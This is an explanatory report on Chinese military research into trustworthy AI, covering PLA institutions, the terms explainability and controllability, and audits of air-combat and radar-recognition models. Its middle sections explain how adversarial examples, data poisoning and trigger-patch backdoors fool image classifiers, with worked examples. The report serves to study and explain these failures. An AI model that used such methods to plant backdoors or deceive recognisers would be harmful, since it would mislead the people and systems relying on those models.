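# Chinese military research on trustworthy AI, its testing and its vulnerability to attack

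## Background on the PLA's research bodies and on how military AI fails

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is building artificial intelligence (AI) into its reconnaissance, weapons and command systems. Chinese researchers have published a large open literature on what can go wrong with military AI. It covers whether an officer can understand why a system gave a particular answer, how to test a system before it enters service, whether its training data are any good, and how an enemy could deceive it. Some of the same researchers also work on deceiving the enemy's AI. Chinese researchers usually call a system that can be relied on "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能), though they disagree about what the term includes.

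Analysts outside China follow this debate mainly through journal articles. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. The term "military-linked research" covers work with at least one author at a PLA body, at a defence-industry institute or at a university with close defence ties. Within this group, a paper by a civilian professor is weaker evidence of what the PLA wants than one from the PLA's own academy.

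Bresnick cautions that even PLA authors may not know about the newest systems or may lack permission to write about them. Open criticism of the PLA can also damage a career, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that China is short of it. That seems a fair way to read these articles, but it is an inference, and it doesn't show how many commanders share the authors' worries.

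### Intelligentization

Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's word for building AI into its forces, the last of three overlapping phases of modernization. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe these phases in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in the same numbers and of the same quality as other major militaries. Informatization connects those weapons and collects data from them. This produces more information than people can handle, and intelligentization uses AI to manage it, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and its military commission, called for faster intelligentization in 2017 and wants a world-class military by the middle of the century. As Bresnick notes, the PLA has deliberately left the term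 vague and has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare.

### Who does the research

The party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission, but a purge has removed most of the commission's members. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) counted two active members in August, including Xi, down from seven. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, gave the same number after the party expelled 33 people on 29 October.

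The Academy of Military Science reports directly to the commission. It writes the PLA's doctrine, the internal guidelines for using forces at every level of war. In 2017 it took in six research institutes, most of them technical, including one for systems engineering and one for defence innovation. According to China Brief's *China's "New" Academy of Military Science*, the purpose was to bring the people who write doctrine closer to the people who build technology. Two years later the two groups still worked mostly apart, and there were few examples of cooperation between institutes.

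The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, is also under the commission. MDWiki's *National University of Defense Technology* lists 2,000 academic staff and 15,700 students. NUDT's College of Electronic Science has a group that works on both interpreting radar images and attacking the software that interprets them.

The Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou is the PLA's cyber school. It used to train officers for the Strategic Support Force, which ran space, cyber and electronic warfare until April 2024, when the PLA split it into three arms directly under the Central Military Commission (Costello, 2025, *The Cyberspace Force*). *The PLA Goes Back to School* (Weiss and Green, 2025) describes how the university's role narrowed to cryptography, network security and heavily mathematical research, as language training moved to NUDT and battlefield information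 assurance to a new university in Wuhan. Most of its cyber graduates now go to the Cyberspace Force. Its researchers have also published as the "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute", which *Picking flowers, making honey* (Joske, 2018) discusses among institutes that do not exist, so counts of PLA papers by affiliation need to include both names.

The defence industry answers to a different branch of the state, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, through an agency called SASTIND. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes the official division of labour. State conglomerates run the large projects and make the equipment. Research institutes, which belong either to the conglomerates or to the military, develop key components and resolve technical bottlenecks. Universities do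 the frontier research. Of the twelve conglomerates, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) matters most for radar. CETC, the space and missile firm CASC and the arms maker NORINCO were also the three state firms that won the most AI contracts in the PLA award notices for 2023 and 2024 that McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

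Civilian universities range from ordinary campuses to what are effectively defence schools. Seven of them, the "Seven Sons of National Defence", belong to the industry ministry and spend about half of their research money on defence. One of the seven, Harbin Institute of Technology, spent 1.973 billion yuan on defence research in 2018, or 52% of its research budget. ASPI's database profile of the university, *Harbin Institute of Technology*, lists ten major defence laboratories and clearance for top-secret work. Joske also found agreements under which SASTIND helps to build up 61 universities run by other agencies, including Tsinghua and Peking. Those figures date from 2019 or earlier. The database has grown since, and ASPI says it now covers nearly 100 civilian universities and 50 PLA institutions.

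By 2009 China had 74 national defence key laboratories, which the PLA and SASTIND supervised jointly. Joske found 39 of them on civilian campuses, so a paper with a civilian address may still have a military sponsor.

### How a classifier works and how it fails

Much of the technical research concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input like an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as tank, truck or howitzer. A classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an image's pixel values into one score per class, and the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

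Training starts from images with known labels. For each image, the training program computes a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gives the correct label a higher probability. (The usual choice is minus the logarithm of that probability.) The program then works out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, shifts all the weights slightly that way, and repeats with more images. After enough rounds, the weights reflect whatever patterns separated the classes in the training set. The procedure does not ensure that a person would recognise those patterns as sensible. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models*, a Chinese review with four of its five authors at NUDT, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021) make the related point that such models depend on large amounts of good data and offer only limited guarantees of reliability.

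**Unfamiliar inputs** cause errors even without an enemy attack. A model trained on images of clean vehicles in open fields may do badly on muddy ones at the edge of a wood. A fixed list of classes makes this worse, because the model's probabilities must add up to one across that list. A model with ten classes will therefore label an eleventh type of vehicle as one of the ten, sometimes with high confidence.

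**Adversarial examples** (对抗样本) are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Write x for the original image as a list of pixel values, and y for its correct label. The altered image is

x' = x + d

where d is the list of changes. The attacker chooses d to maximise the model's loss on x + d with label y, while keeping d below a size limit e. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than e in either direction. Other versions limit the overall size of the change, or the number of pixels that change at all. The calculation is close to training in reverse: it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels so that the loss goes up.

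A linear classifier shows how changes this small can matter. Take one that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values (a 100 by 100 image, with black as 0 and white as 1) by its own weight and adds up the results, so that a positive total means "tank". Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.05. To hide a tank, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Every one of those changes lowers the score, and together they lower it by

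10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5.

A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image, too small for anyone to see, yet the score has fallen from 2 to −3. Under the standard conversion from scores to probabilities (the logistic function), the classifier's probability for "tank" has dropped from 88% to 5%.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, most of the changes cancel out. With weights all of size 0.05, the score typically moves by about 0.05, a hundred times less than under the attack. That ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still be highly vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

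Deep neural networks are not linear, but over small changes they are often close enough to linear for the trick to work. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Sun and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by e in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the directions after each one. Both need the model's weights, which makes them "white-box" attacks. "Black-box" attacks don't use the weights and may, for example, send the model many inputs and study its outputs. Of the 32 entries in the review's table of attacks, 16 are white-box, 15 are black-box and one works either way. An army will seldom have the weights of its enemy's models, so black-box attacks are probably more relevant in war. Even a black-box attacker needs some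 way to get the change into the picture. A physical attack makes the change on a real object or signal, for instance on the vehicle itself, which is much harder than editing a stored file.

Robustness (鲁棒性) is how well a model keeps its accuracy when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. A robustness figure means little unless it is reported with the attack used and the limit on how much that attack could change the input. In the review's example of ship recognition in radar images, average accuracy was 63% under the FGSM attack and 29% under the PGD attack. A stronger attack than those tested might reduce it further.

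In **data poisoning**, the attacker corrupts the training data, for example by adding pictures of trucks labelled "tank", so that the finished model makes mistakes. Sun and colleagues contrast this with "evasion", in which the attacker alters inputs once the model is in use. Poisoning requires access to the training data or to a source the developers collect it from.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour, planted in a model or its software, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoning the training data is one way to plant it. For example, an attacker adds a small painted patch to some of the training images of tanks and labels those images "truck". The model learns to tell tanks from trucks, but also to classify a tank with the patch as a truck. It will do as well as a clean model on an ordinary acceptance test, because no test image contains the patch. Someone who supplies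 a finished model can plant a backdoor without access to the buyer's data.

### Radar images and the MSTAR collection

A large share of the Chinese work on these failures uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses as it flies and records the echoes. A longer antenna gives finer detail, so a computer combines echoes from many points along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them all. The radar provides its own illumination and its pulses pass through cloud, so it works at night and in bad weather.

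A SAR image resembles a grainy black-and-white photograph, but people who read it as one make mistakes, because its brightness measures how much radar energy returned to the antenna. A smooth road reflects the pulse away and looks black, while a right-angled corner between a tank's turret and hull reflects it straight back and shows up as a bright dot. A tank therefore appears as a cluster of dots next to a dark shadow, and their arrangement changes when the tank turns by a few degrees. Tall objects appear to lean towards the radar, because the image sorts echoes by distance and the top of a tower is nearer to the aircraft than its base. Speckle, a grain caused by echoes interfering with each other inside a single pixel, covers the whole image. An analyst may be too unsure of what the image shows to question the software's classification. The grain probably also makes small adversarial changes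 easier to hide.

Automatic target recognition is software that classifies an object in sensor data, for example as one type of tank. With SAR, it usually first finds spots brighter than the background, then discards the ones that can't be vehicles, and finally cuts a small image around each remaining spot and classifies it.

The standard test set for that last step is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public US collection of radar images from the 1990s. In its usual form it contains ten types of vehicle, most of them Soviet designs: two tanks, several armoured carriers and scout cars, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. The radar imaged them from all sides at a resolution of about 0.3 metres. Most studies use 2,747 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees for training, and 2,425 taken at 15 degrees for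 testing. This test is easy because the images show the same ten types, and generally the same individual vehicles, from an angle only two degrees lower. A high score is therefore poor evidence of how well a model would cope with camouflage nets, foliage or a vehicle outside the ten types. The programme's designers knew this and defined harder "extended operating conditions", such as steeper angles and different versions of the same tank.

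MSTAR images are small, commonly 128 by 128 pixels, but that is still 16,384 pixels. With the same weights and pixel change as in the linear example, the worst-case shift in the score would be about 8.

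## What Chinese defence writers mean by trustworthy AI

The phrase 可信人工智能 (trustworthy AI) comes from civilian computer science. He Jifeng, a Chinese computer scientist known for methods of proving programs correct, proposed it as a goal in 2017. Officials mostly used other words at first. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must keep AI secure, reliable and controllable. A national committee of experts on AI governance (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) chose "responsible" (负责任) as the main term for its June 2019 principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则*. The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021, *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, included "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) among six basic requirements.

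Two months earlier, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) had published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the online retailer JD. CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defence industry, but the white paper is about companies and their customers. Its core issues are stability, explainability and fairness. Its proposals include new laws, commercial insurance for AI, and federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data.

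Little of this was unique to China. Matt Sheehan's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (MacroPolo, 2021) lists the paper's five characteristics: reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, protective of data, clear about responsibility, and diverse and inclusive. The consulting firm Deloitte had published almost the same list a year earlier. CAICT began testing companies' products under the "trustworthy AI" label in April 2021, three months before the paper came out.

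Chinese defence writers were worried about trust in AI before the white paper appeared. In March 2020 Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors wrote about AI and nuclear weapons in a missile journal, 飞航导弹. Bresnick cites their article for the view that AI systems are harder to trust when they are not explainable, though it may not use the full phrase "trustworthy AI". The worry may well predate 2020, when Bresnick's sample begins.

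By 2022 Chinese diplomats were also using the word "trustworthy". In a working paper for the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, China divided such weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expected. It must have all five features, so a weapon that can be stopped would not be banned even if it recognises targets badly. An acceptable weapon must stay under human control and be usable in a "safe, trustworthy, reliable and controllable" way (安全、可信、可靠、可控). The definition of an acceptable weapon depends mostly on those four words, and 可信 ("trustworthy") is the vaguest of them.

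### The component terms

The fullest set of Chinese definitions with military authors dates from August 2024. A 14-member working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) compiled it. The group included two professors from NUDT and two people who had worked at the PLA's National Defence University. CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), also published in English as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*, uses a slightly longer form, 可信赖的人工智能. The group took its definitions largely from civilian standards and policy papers, including the CAICT white paper for explainability. None of the definitions includes a threshold or a way to measure whether a system meets it.

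**Explainability** (可解释性) means that a system can show people, in a form they understand, how it reached a decision or prediction. A staff officer whose software recommends moving a brigade should be able to see which reports led to the recommendation. The group doesn't require the system to show that its decision was the best one, so a system could meet this standard and still make a bad decision.

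**Controllability** (可控性), which the group also calls "human control", means that people can direct, supervise, interrupt and stop the system, and that a person bears final responsibility. Controlling an armed drone in this way requires a working radio link, an abort command and enough time to use it. According to CISS, the related phrase "purposeful human control" (有目的的人类控制) is not an official military term. The group understands it to mean that a person gives final confirmation at critical points, such as checking a target, locking on to it and firing.

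**Reliability** (可靠性) is a system's ability to keep working as designed under varied conditions. It also includes some resistance to malicious attack and a fallback for serious trouble. For example, a reconnaissance drone might fly home if its navigation model fails.

**Predictability** (可预测性) means that people can foresee what the system will do in different conditions. It differs from reliability, since a gun that always shoots two metres to the left is predictable but unreliable. A planning program that keeps winning exercises with moves nobody foresaw is reliable but unpredictable, and a commander could find that harder to accept because neighbouring units have to coordinate with it.

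**Robustness** (鲁棒性, a transliteration of the English word) has no separate entry in the glossary. The group includes resistance to attack in its definitions of both reliability and predictability, so they don't distinguish a target recogniser that works well in ordinary use from one that also withstands deception.

The group lists **fairness** (公平性), or freedom from bias (偏见), as a desirable quality but does not define it. In civilian writing, fairness usually concerns discrimination between groups of people. In a weapon, bias is better understood as a consistent error in one direction. For example, a recogniser trained on too many images of missile launchers may mistake trucks for launchers.

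Bresnick points out that the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". A writer who calls for 安全 AI may therefore be thinking of accidents, enemy hackers or both, and readers can tell which only from the context.

### The trust findings of the CSET study

Bresnick's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the best available survey of how defence writers use these terms. Bresnick took the articles from CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, as it stood on 30 March 2023. The search covered titles and abstracts, and paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", and "artificial intelligence" with "weapon". Bresnick discarded the irrelevant results, read the rest in full, and recorded the concerns and recommendations in the 59 articles that discuss barriers.

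More than three-quarters of those 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. NUDT was the most common affiliation.

None of the search terms refers to trust, so the search did not select papers for discussing it. But three of the four military terms concern nuclear forces or relations between great powers, so fear of escalation is probably more common in these results than in Chinese military writing as a whole.

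The table below summarises the concerns about trust that Bresnick lists. The last column shows how many different articles the study's notes cite for each quality.

| Quality | Concerns in the Chinese articles | Articles cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | One of the main bottlenecks for AI; machine learning is a "black box"; the methods used in autonomous weapons reduce it; risky in nuclear command and early warning; weakens trust; creates hidden dangers | 13 |
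| Controllability | People may be unable to control AI fully, which could endanger society; military use needs restrictions for that reason | 2 |
| Reliability | AI's limits make military use harder; autonomous weapons have reliability problems; poor weapons could raise the chance of war between great powers | 5 |
| Robustness and security | AI's weaknesses leave it vulnerable; adversarial examples can deceive neural networks | 2 |
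| Predictability | Still very limited; the "black box" and the methods used in autonomous weapons reduce it; its absence makes accidents and mistakes more likely | 5 |
| Bias | A significant concern, especially in image recognition | 1 |

The table is based on 18 articles, 13 of which appear under explainability. Two articles about law and regulation appear under controllability, the quality that Chinese leaders and diplomats stress most. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Bresnick gave examples and did not count every author who shared a view.

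There is also less evidence about the PLA's own systems than the table suggests. Zeng Zilin's August 2020 article in NUDT's journal 国防科技, which supports five of the study's twenty entries, is about the American military. Two more of the 18 appear from their titles to be about American or Russian forces, and others discuss arms control or AI in general. Some of these passages could be indirect criticism of the PLA, since Chinese authors may find it safer to describe a problem as America's or everybody's. They could also just be summaries of foreign debates, as they appear to be.

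Bresnick warns about censorship too. Authors may hold back views that depart from the party's position, and the state can remove whole publications from the record. Both would remove criticism, so the published doubts probably understate those held in the field. The authors' limited access to secret programmes could instead lead them to overstate problems, since they may describe faults that engineers have already fixed in newer equipment they have never seen. For these reasons, Bresnick does not claim that the authors have any influence inside the PLA.

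Many of the writers are nonetheless enthusiastic about military AI and expect it to bring faster decisions and more precise strikes. In Bresnick's reading, they favour building the new systems despite the risks. Only a few go as far as Ma Zhixuan, who in 2021 explicitly advised caution in applying AI to war. The study also found complaints about weak testing and scarce combat data, which affect trust because officers have little else on which to base it.

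### One word, several worries

Writers who agree that AI must be explainable can fear quite different things. In a 2022 article on AI in nuclear forces, Han Hongtao worries about systems for nuclear command or early warning. If such a system falsely reports incoming missiles and the duty officer can't see which sensor readings produced the alarm, the officer has no good way to dismiss it, and the mistake could start a war.

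Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang wrote in 2021 about military communications networks. Bresnick cites them for the concern that people may not trust recommendations they can't understand. This is nearly the opposite of the nuclear example, in which the officer trusts the machine too much. Officers might ignore sound advice from a network program, and the PLA's money would be wasted if nobody used the software. An explanation might help in both cases, but if the nuclear alarm is false, a persuasive explanation could make the officer trust it more.

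Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou mention the weak explainability of machine learning in a 2020 article on how to evaluate a missile seeker's resistance to jamming. The seeker, the part that finds and follows the target, has no operator who must be persuaded to trust it. Poor explainability is more likely to be a problem for the engineer, who can't tell whether the seeker has learned to recognise the target or some quirk of the test range, which could make the missile miss.

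Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting argued in 2022 that AI only calculates, so it can't make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. Other writers in the study fear that autonomous systems will attack friendly forces. Attacks on civilians and on friendly forces can result from the same technical fault, a classifier mislabelling an object, though a commander might weigh them very differently.

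Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, two PLA-affiliated authors, warned in 2022 that relying too heavily on AI could lead to unintended escalation. Sun Haiyong, writing about the United States the same year, was concerned that unreliable AI weapons would make conflict between great powers more likely. Most of the writers Bresnick cites expect AI and related technologies to harm strategic stability, for instance by encouraging pre-emptive strikes.

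A call for more trustworthy military AI doesn't by itself show concern for civilians or for peace. A reader has to look at which failure the author describes and who suffers from it.

### Defence writing in 2025 and 2026

Official statements have continued to emphasise controllability. On 11 March 2026, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, answered a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran by warning against giving algorithms the power of life and death. The ministry published his remarks under the title *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, which calls for military AI to remain under human leadership and not run out of control. The remarks are good evidence of the position China wants to hold in public, but they are only weak evidence of how the PLA sets up its own systems.

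Sun Bolin, a major general born in 1936, once ran the operations research institute of the Academy of Military Science. Sun's *强军利器的人工智能技术* (2026) deals mostly with what AI can do for command, weapons, training and logistics. A short paragraph on risks covers cost, hacking, information leaks, and the ethics and law of automated killing. Sun adds that people still come first in the age of AI and tells readers not to treat the technology as a god.

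The phrase "trustworthy AI" appears in that article only in the reference list, in the title of a civilian survey. The citation means little, because the list also includes papers on orthodontics and prostate scans. The list is more useful as a guide to what the PLA's own newspaper prints, because it includes 13 articles published in *PLA Daily* (解放军报) from January to August 2025. One warns about "AI hallucination" (AI幻觉), meaning answers that look reasonable but are false or impossible to verify.

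Sun Bolin also discusses that problem, and blames it mainly on the mixed quality of what models learn from the internet. Bresnick's articles, which date from before large language models came into wide use, barely mention it. The earlier writers feared classifiers that give the wrong label or black boxes that give no reasons. A language model can give a fluent reason for a false answer, so asking it to explain itself offers less protection than they might have hoped. In the same article, submitted in September 2025, Sun also wrote that large models for military command had not yet made a real breakthrough, but urged the PLA to plan for them anyway.

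Other recent work treats reliability as part of fighting power. Chen Yiling, Chen Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that software support has grown from an auxiliary service into a core factor in the combat effectiveness of intelligent weapons. Their paper, *智能化武器系统中软件保障发展趋势探究*, was published in the journal of the PLA's Information Engineering University. They see limits in how well current methods adapt to the battlefield. Their remedies include digital twins, which are running computer copies of a piece of equipment, and AI that maintains the software by itself, though this AI would presumably need some assurance too.

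Chinese writers also continue to fear escalation, and often attribute the danger to the United States. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), the civilian scholars Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argue that US military AI could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes. They want global rules for military AI, more cooperation with Washington, and considerably stronger intelligentized forces for China.

Engineers have begun to build these concepts into working systems. *ReXNet*, a "trustworthy AI framework" for the security of aircraft and satellite systems, estimates the model's confidence and explains which inputs drove its answer. It is also meant to flag inputs that lie outside what the model has learned, which addresses the problem of the classifier that forces an unfamiliar vehicle into one of ten known types. Its developers tested it on intrusions into drone control links, engine faults, and false messages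 injected into aircraft position broadcasts. They report that it stayed highly accurate while adding the confidence estimates and explanations. The tests used standard datasets, though, and confidence estimates are most useful in combat, where the inputs may not resemble any of those datasets.

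## Explainability in an air-combat system and a radar recogniser

Explainability drew more complaints than any other quality in the articles that Bresnick surveyed. Two groups with defence ties have since tried to explain the decisions of military models. One, at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, built an air-combat program that comments on its own manoeuvres. The other, at NUDT, examined radar recognisers that score above 90% on the MSTAR test and found that they relied heavily on the ground around the vehicles.

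### The air-combat program from Xi'an

The first public account of the Xi'an program was a 2024 newspaper story, Chen's *Breaking the black box*, which reported that the researchers had overcome a hurdle that had baffled militaries for years. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* credits the system to Zhang Dong, an associate professor at Northwestern Polytechnical University. The paper behind the story is almost certainly *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Zhang is its second author, and its abstract describes the same steps as the press accounts, in the same order. Four of its five authors also worked on a follow-up, *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gives the university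 as their address and lists no PLA body. The university is one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, which have close defence ties, so the work is linked to the military through the university.

The program learns to fight by deep reinforcement learning. A neural network receives the state of a simulated fight, such as the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, and chooses a manoeuvre. The simulator computes what happens next, and a reward function scores the result, for example by adding points for getting behind the opponent and subtracting points for being shot down. Training adjusts the network's weights to make choices that led to more points more likely. Nobody tells the network to "attack" or "evade", and nothing inside it has to correspond to those words.

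To describe the network's behaviour in such terms, Yang and colleagues added a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that estimates something hidden (here the intention) from a series of observations (here the manoeuvres). Suppose that there are only two intentions, attack and evade, and that each starts at 50%. If attackers turn towards the enemy 80% of the time and evaders 20%, one such turn raises "attack" to 80%. Intentions can change, so the model discounts this a little before the next observation. With a 90% chance that an intention persists, "attack" slips to

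0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

If the aircraft then accelerates, which attackers do 60% of the time and evaders 30%, the estimate rises to 85%.

The model first has to identify the manoeuvre being flown. In the follow-up, Xiong and colleagues distinguish ten manoeuvres, from level flight to a barrel roll, by how speed, heading and altitude change. In a climb, for instance, speed falls, heading stays constant and altitude rises.

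The method also calculates how important each decision is. A common way to do this in reinforcement learning is to compare the network's predicted scores for the best and worst available actions. If the scores are nearly equal, the choice hardly matters and a pilot can ignore it.

The explanations use simple language, data and charts, according to iHLS's *No More Blackbox*, a summary of the newspaper's report. They cover the combat situation, the manoeuvre, the intention behind it and the importance of each instruction to the flight controller. According to Inquirer Tech, an experienced pilot can use them to find the program's mistakes. Yang and colleagues used the inferred intentions to revise the reward function and the training strategy. If the charts showed the aircraft continuing to attack as a missile approached, for example, an engineer could increase the penalty for ignoring missiles.

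iHLS reports that the system reached an almost perfect win rate after 20,000 rounds of training, compared with 90% after 50,000 rounds for a conventional "black box" AI. These figures are evidence that the revised training works, but they don't show that the explanations are correct. A better reward function would speed up learning even if the network had none of the intentions attributed to it. The win rate also depends on the opponent, which iHLS does not identify.

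All of this happened in ground simulators. The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* (2023) describes an earlier real flight by a different team, led by Huang Juntao at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a PLA institute. An AI on board a small drone fought a second drone that a pilot controlled from the ground. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because the human couldn't shake off the AI. Huang's team stressed that this is much harder than simulation because a small aircraft carries little computing power and the real environment is less predictable. The article mentions no explanations from Huang's program, so the flight isn't evidence that the Xi'an method works in the air.

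### Shapley values

The NUDT researchers studied recognisers that others had designed, to find out which parts of a radar image the models relied on. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides each image into three regions: the vehicle, its shadow, and the clutter, meaning the echoes from the ground around it. All five authors are at NUDT's College of Electronic Science, so this is the PLA's own research.

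They wanted to know how much each region adds to the model's score for the correct class, which depends on which other regions are already in the input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, accounts for this by averaging each region's contribution over every possible order of adding the regions.

Take only two regions, vehicle and clutter, and suppose the model gives these scores:

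| What the model sees | Score for the correct class |
| --- | --- |
| Neither region | 0 |
| Vehicle only | 6 |
| Clutter only | 4 |
| Both | 12 |

If the vehicle comes first, it adds 6 − 0 = 6. If it comes after the clutter, it adds 12 − 4 = 8. Its Shapley value is the average:

½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (12 − 4) = 7.

The same calculation for the clutter gives ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (12 − 6) = 5. The two values add up to 12, the full rise in the score, so the vehicle accounts for 58% of the rise and the clutter for 42%. Together the regions score 12, which is 2 points more than the sum of their separate scores, 6 and 4. Li and colleagues also measure this difference, which they call the interaction. With three regions, the same averaging covers six possible orders.

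A network always receives a full image, so Li and colleagues had to define what "not seeing" a region meant. They filled the region with faint random noise. Black would have been a poor choice because a radar shadow is already nearly black, so blacking it out would have changed almost nothing.

### What the radar recognisers relied on

They tested eight models on the standard ten-vehicle version of MSTAR. Three were designed for radar images (A-ConvNet, AM-CNN and MVGGNet) and five for ordinary photographs. The shares below are averages over five runs.

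| Model | Weights (millions) | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
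| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the contributions, and for 36% on average. In the four largest models it counted for more than the vehicle. ConvNeXtTiny relied on clutter most and also had the highest test accuracy, so someone choosing a model by its score would have picked the one that paid least attention to the target. (A clutter share of 50% doesn't mean that half the correct answers would be lost without the clutter. It describes how the score is made up.)

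The shadow is a legitimate clue because its outline reflects the vehicle's shape, but in seven of the eight models the strongest interaction was between vehicle and clutter. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle's contribution was negative for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, so on balance the model scored the correct class higher with noise in place of the vehicle.

Part of the cause is how the US programme collected the images. All the sites were flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the radar echo, and the backgrounds differed between vehicle types. The training and test images came from similar scenes, so a model that learned to identify vehicles by the grass around them would pass the test. Li and colleagues found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness varied between vehicle types, and that the pattern was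 almost the same in the training and test sets.

They then removed that clue by drawing a new brightness ratio for each image at random from a narrow range, 11 to 14 decibels, and rescaling the clutter to match. The clutter's share fell, which confirms that brightness was part of the problem. But the rescaling left the texture of the ground intact, and the models with the most weights still relied on clutter. The researchers concluded that larger models can memorise more of that texture.

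Li and colleagues expect such models to be less robust in other surroundings, but didn't test them on new terrain. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes the same problem, finding that current radar recognisers still lack comprehensive interpretability. It proposes a recogniser whose reasoning people can follow.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

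An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it describes what the computation did. It can easily be plausible without being faithful. The intention model in the Xi'an system works from the aircraft's manoeuvres, much as a human observer would. If the network turned towards the enemy only because its simulated opponents always broke left at that point, the commentary would still read "attack", and a pilot would have no warning that the same turn might fail against a real opponent.

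One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to remove the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Yang and colleagues' abstract reports simulations and comparisons that show the combat method is effective, but it reports no test of this kind.

The NUDT audit comes closer to explaining the model itself than a commentary on flight paths does, because Shapley values are calculated from the model's own responses to altered images. The brightness experiment is stronger evidence, because it changed a suspected cause and found the predicted effect. But Li and colleagues measured that effect with Shapley values again, so the experiment would not have revealed an error in the measure. Images with a noise-filled hole are also unlike anything in the training set, and a model may respond to the hole itself. A more independent check would be to paste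 the vehicles onto each other's backgrounds and test whether the models with the highest clutter shares make the most mistakes.

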